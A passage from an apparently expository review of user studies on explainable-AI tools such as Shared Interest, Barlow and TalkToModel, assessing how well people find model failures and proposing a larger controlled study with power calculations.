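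The researcher had helped develop the saliency method and had already examined the same reviews by hand, so the session allows a rough comparison. With Shared Interest, the researcher spotted the model's reliance on words like "beautiful" more quickly and found the incomplete annotations for the first time.

This is better evidence than a newcomer's first impression, but it comes from a second look at familiar data with the tool's developers present. Some of the improvement may have come from looking again with a clearer question. The incomplete annotations are the firmest finding, since anyone can confirm one by reading the review. The session didn't test whether reliance on "beautiful" made the model less accurate on some group of reviews.

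Case studies like these can show that a tool makes a discovery possible, and they often reveal uses its developers had not thought of. Without a control group, they can't show how many of the discoveries people would have made without the tool. They also can't show how often the tool leads people to a wrong conclusion, because the sessions had no procedure for detecting wrong conclusions.

### Aggregated explanations and a planted bias

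Krause, who had led the work on the hospital admissions tool, later ran an experiment with a control group. In *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018) asked 100 people to judge two models that predicted whether a house would have a high or low price. One model was trained on data with a planted bias that made larger houses tend to be cheap. This biased model was more accurate than the other (88.3 percent against 82.0 percent), so anyone who judged by accuracy alone would choose the wrong model.

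The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 25. Two groups saw the houses in a table, one with an explanation for each prediction and one without. The other two saw histograms that combined many houses, again with or without explanations. Krause and colleagues say the combined view lets people compare meaningful subsets, such as correct and incorrect predictions, which a filter also allows.

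They concluded that people detected the bias significantly more often with aggregated explanations than with individual ones, and that individual explanations may have made people worse at detecting it. If so, the advantage of aggregation came partly from avoiding that harm, and its gain over no explanations could be much smaller.

The p-values for the two significant differences in bias detection were 0.036 and 0.031. Four groups form six pairs, and a simple correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0083, so the result is only suggestive. Krause and colleagues call the study work in progress, suggest more targeted studies, and ask whether experts would behave differently.

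Planting a bias strengthened the design because it gave the researchers a known answer to compare people's comments with. However, they chose a bias that people could find in all four conditions. They expect histograms to have a larger advantage with bigger datasets or more complex errors, which the experiment didn't include.

A quarter of the people who found the bias did not change their minds about which model to trust. One wrote that if the data showed it was true, it was "more trustworthy than my common sense". An interface can therefore help people find a fault without changing which model they trust, and a study that measures only trust would not record that they found it.

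### Failures that the software had already found

In the studies of Barlow, people interpreted failures rather than looking for them. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) built Barlow around a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. The features such a network detects are easier to turn into recognisable pictures. Barlow uses them to grow a small decision tree that separates a model's errors from its correct predictions.

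For photographs labelled "purse", the tree selected a feature that seems to respond to buckles. The model was wrong on 30.9 percent of all purses and on 41.8 percent of those where the feature was weak. This group contained 64 percent of the errors, so it must have made up about 47 percent of the purses. The error rate on the remaining purses was therefore about 21 percent, half the rate in the group.

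The software counts these errors, so the counts don't depend on a participant's opinion. But the tree uses this feature because it separated errors well in the same photographs, so the difference may be smaller in new ones. The numbers also describe photographs with a weak feature, so somebody would have to label the purses for buckles to test whether "purses without buckles" describes them accurately.

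Singla and colleagues asked 312 online workers to describe 1,200 visualisations of such features, with about five workers viewing each. More than 800 features received average ratings above 3 for both ease of understanding and confidence. These ratings don't measure whether the descriptions were correct. Workers found one feature for scuba divers easy to understand, yet their short descriptions of it included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like".

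Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft then used Barlow for an hour each. They studied two groups of photographs. The first came from a set the researchers had selected because its features were easy to describe, and the second was chosen at random. All fourteen could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could for both. One said that a feature for seat belts looked like a hair detector and should not be used. Most of the practitioners' ideas for fixing the errors involved collecting more data.

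The practitioners didn't use another tool for comparison, and Barlow had already found the groups with high error rates. The study gives some evidence that people can understand such groups and think of ways to address them. It doesn't show whether the practitioners would have found the same failures without Barlow, or whether their explanations of the failures were correct.

### A chat interface against a dashboard

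In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared TalkToModel, which lets people ask about a model in ordinary sentences, with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source tool with tabs and menus. They tested both with questions that had known answers. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it.

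Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with each interface. The two sets of questions were similar but had different details, and the order varied.

| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Machine learning group, dashboard | Machine learning group, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
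| Accuracy on those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| All questions answered correctly | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row is the product of the first two. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. These large differences on an objective measure are the clearest result in any of these comparisons.

However, people had to look up answers to these questions, not discover a failure. Only one of the five questions in each set was about errors, and it asked for a count, such as how many people the model wrongly predicted would have diabetes. The others were about which features mattered or what would happen if a patient's measurements changed. TalkToModel can also describe the kinds of patients that the model often gets wrong, but none of the questions asked for that.

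Almost half of the mistakes people made with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for individual predictions. To answer them, people had to find the right tab, choose an explanation for the right patient and rank the features. The dashboard contained the information, but many people didn't reach it. People could also miss faults in a tool for filtering explanations if they have to combine several controls correctly to see them.

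With TalkToModel, the machine learning group correctly answered every question they attempted, but only 53.8 percent said they would be more likely to use it in future. One participant said they would "almost always rather look at the data" and draw their own conclusion. Preference and performance can therefore differ in either direction, so studies that measure only preference call for caution.

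### Other recent experiments

Other recent controlled studies had people check one output at a time, so they provide only indirect evidence about searching a collection. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared an ordinary written chain of reasoning with three interactive formats. Accuracy tended to be higher with the interactive formats for most of the nine error types, but the differences between formats were not significant for any single type. The paper concludes that the benefits extend across error types, which may be true, but nine non-significant results can't establish it. Each of those nine tests also used less data than an overall comparison would.

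*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for checking the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. The interface lists requirements and assumptions and links each one to the steps where the agent dealt with it. People found errors faster with the interface, but they also had more false confidence. A filtered list of explanations could also create false confidence if people assume a tidy list shows everything important.

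An earlier review, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), covered 97 papers with user studies of explanations, 15 of which examined whether explanations help people detect undesired behaviour in a model. Across the review, explanations made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on objective tests of understanding. The higher ratings for ExCritique are consistent with the first finding, but without verified errors they provide little evidence about actual understanding.

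### A study that would settle more

A better study would have people write down failure hypotheses and would then test those hypotheses on new cases. It should include planted failures, so that the researchers know what there is to find and can count what people missed. It should also include natural failures, to check whether the results carry over to faults that nobody designed.

The researchers could prepare four image models, each trained on a different subject. Three would have two planted faults, one that a heatmap can highlight, such as reliance on a tag, and one that it can't easily show, such as reliance on overall brightness. The fourth would have no planted fault, to reveal how often people report one anyway. Each participant would use all four of these interfaces, each with a different model:

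- **Filtering without explanations.** People can sort and filter by label, prediction and confidence.
- **Explanations with sorting only.** People also see explanations and their scores, and can sort by any column but not filter.
- **Explanations with filtering.** People can sort and filter by everything, including explanation scores.
- **Automated search.** Software proposes groups or hypotheses, and people decide which to accept.

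Comparing an interface that has explanations and filters with one that has only filters would show what the explanations add. If the second interface had no filters, an advantage from filtering could be mistaken for an advantage from explanations. To show what filtering adds, a study would compare two interfaces that have explanations but no automated search, one with filters and one without, as in the ExCritique study.

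Tools for the automated search already exist. Zhang and colleagues have turned GH-ESD, their method for testing whether errors increase with a suspected condition, into an interactive tool. Users discuss hypotheses with it in a chat window beside a gallery of the data, then choose which ones the software verifies. *CLEAR* (2025) describes a system that lists recurring issues in written output and charts how their frequencies change when a user applies a filter.

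How such results appear on screen may matter too. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) studied how 16 participants reviewed automatically detected biases shown in a recommendation list or through visual cues. A larger study should use one presentation, chosen beforehand, for all participants.

Participants would have 40 minutes with each model and rate their confidence in every hypothesis. Labellers who don't know which interface produced a hypothesis would then find new cases that fit it, and the researchers would compare the performance gap with a threshold set in advance. For a planted cue, they would also add or remove the cue and see whether the answer changes. The main result would be the number of distinct, confirmed failures per person. The researchers would also count the refuted hypotheses and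 check how confident people were in them, to see whether an interface also produces false discoveries.

ExCritique's result gives a starting point for the number of participants. The average difference was 0.75 flags, and the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two counts was about 1.34. Dividing the first by the second gives a standardised effect, d, of 0.56. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size when everyone uses both interfaces, a study needs about

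n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 2 = 7.84 / 0.31 + 2 = 27 people

ExCritique had 16 participants. The real effect may be smaller than measured, because small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects. The interval for the difference runs almost down to zero, and a study would need nearly 9,000 people to detect an effect at the lower end.

Verification would probably shrink the effect as well. Suppose that each flag in the ExCritique study had an even chance of being real, whichever interface the person was using. The average difference would halve, but the luck of which flags turned out to be real would add new variation, and d would fall to about 0.31. It is therefore sensible to plan for half the measured effect:

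| Design | Participants if d is 0.56 | Participants if the effect is half as large |
|---|---|---|
| Two interfaces, everyone uses both | 27 | 102 |
| Four interfaces, everyone uses all of them | 37 | 137 |
| Four interfaces, each person uses one | 220 | 870 |

The designs with four interfaces compare filtered explanations with each of the three alternatives, so their numbers include a correction for three comparisons. The number in the last row is much larger because that design compares separate groups, so differences in skill between people no longer cancel out. It uses the spread of the counts in the ExCritique study, which gives a standardised effect of 0.62.

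With 137 people each doing four 40-minute sessions, the study would take about 365 hours of participants' time, plus the labelling. A team that can't run a study this large could keep only the two interfaces with filtering, one with explanations and one without. This would take about 102 people and 136 hours, and would test whether explanation scores help people find failures they would otherwise miss, the question the ExCritique study leaves most open.
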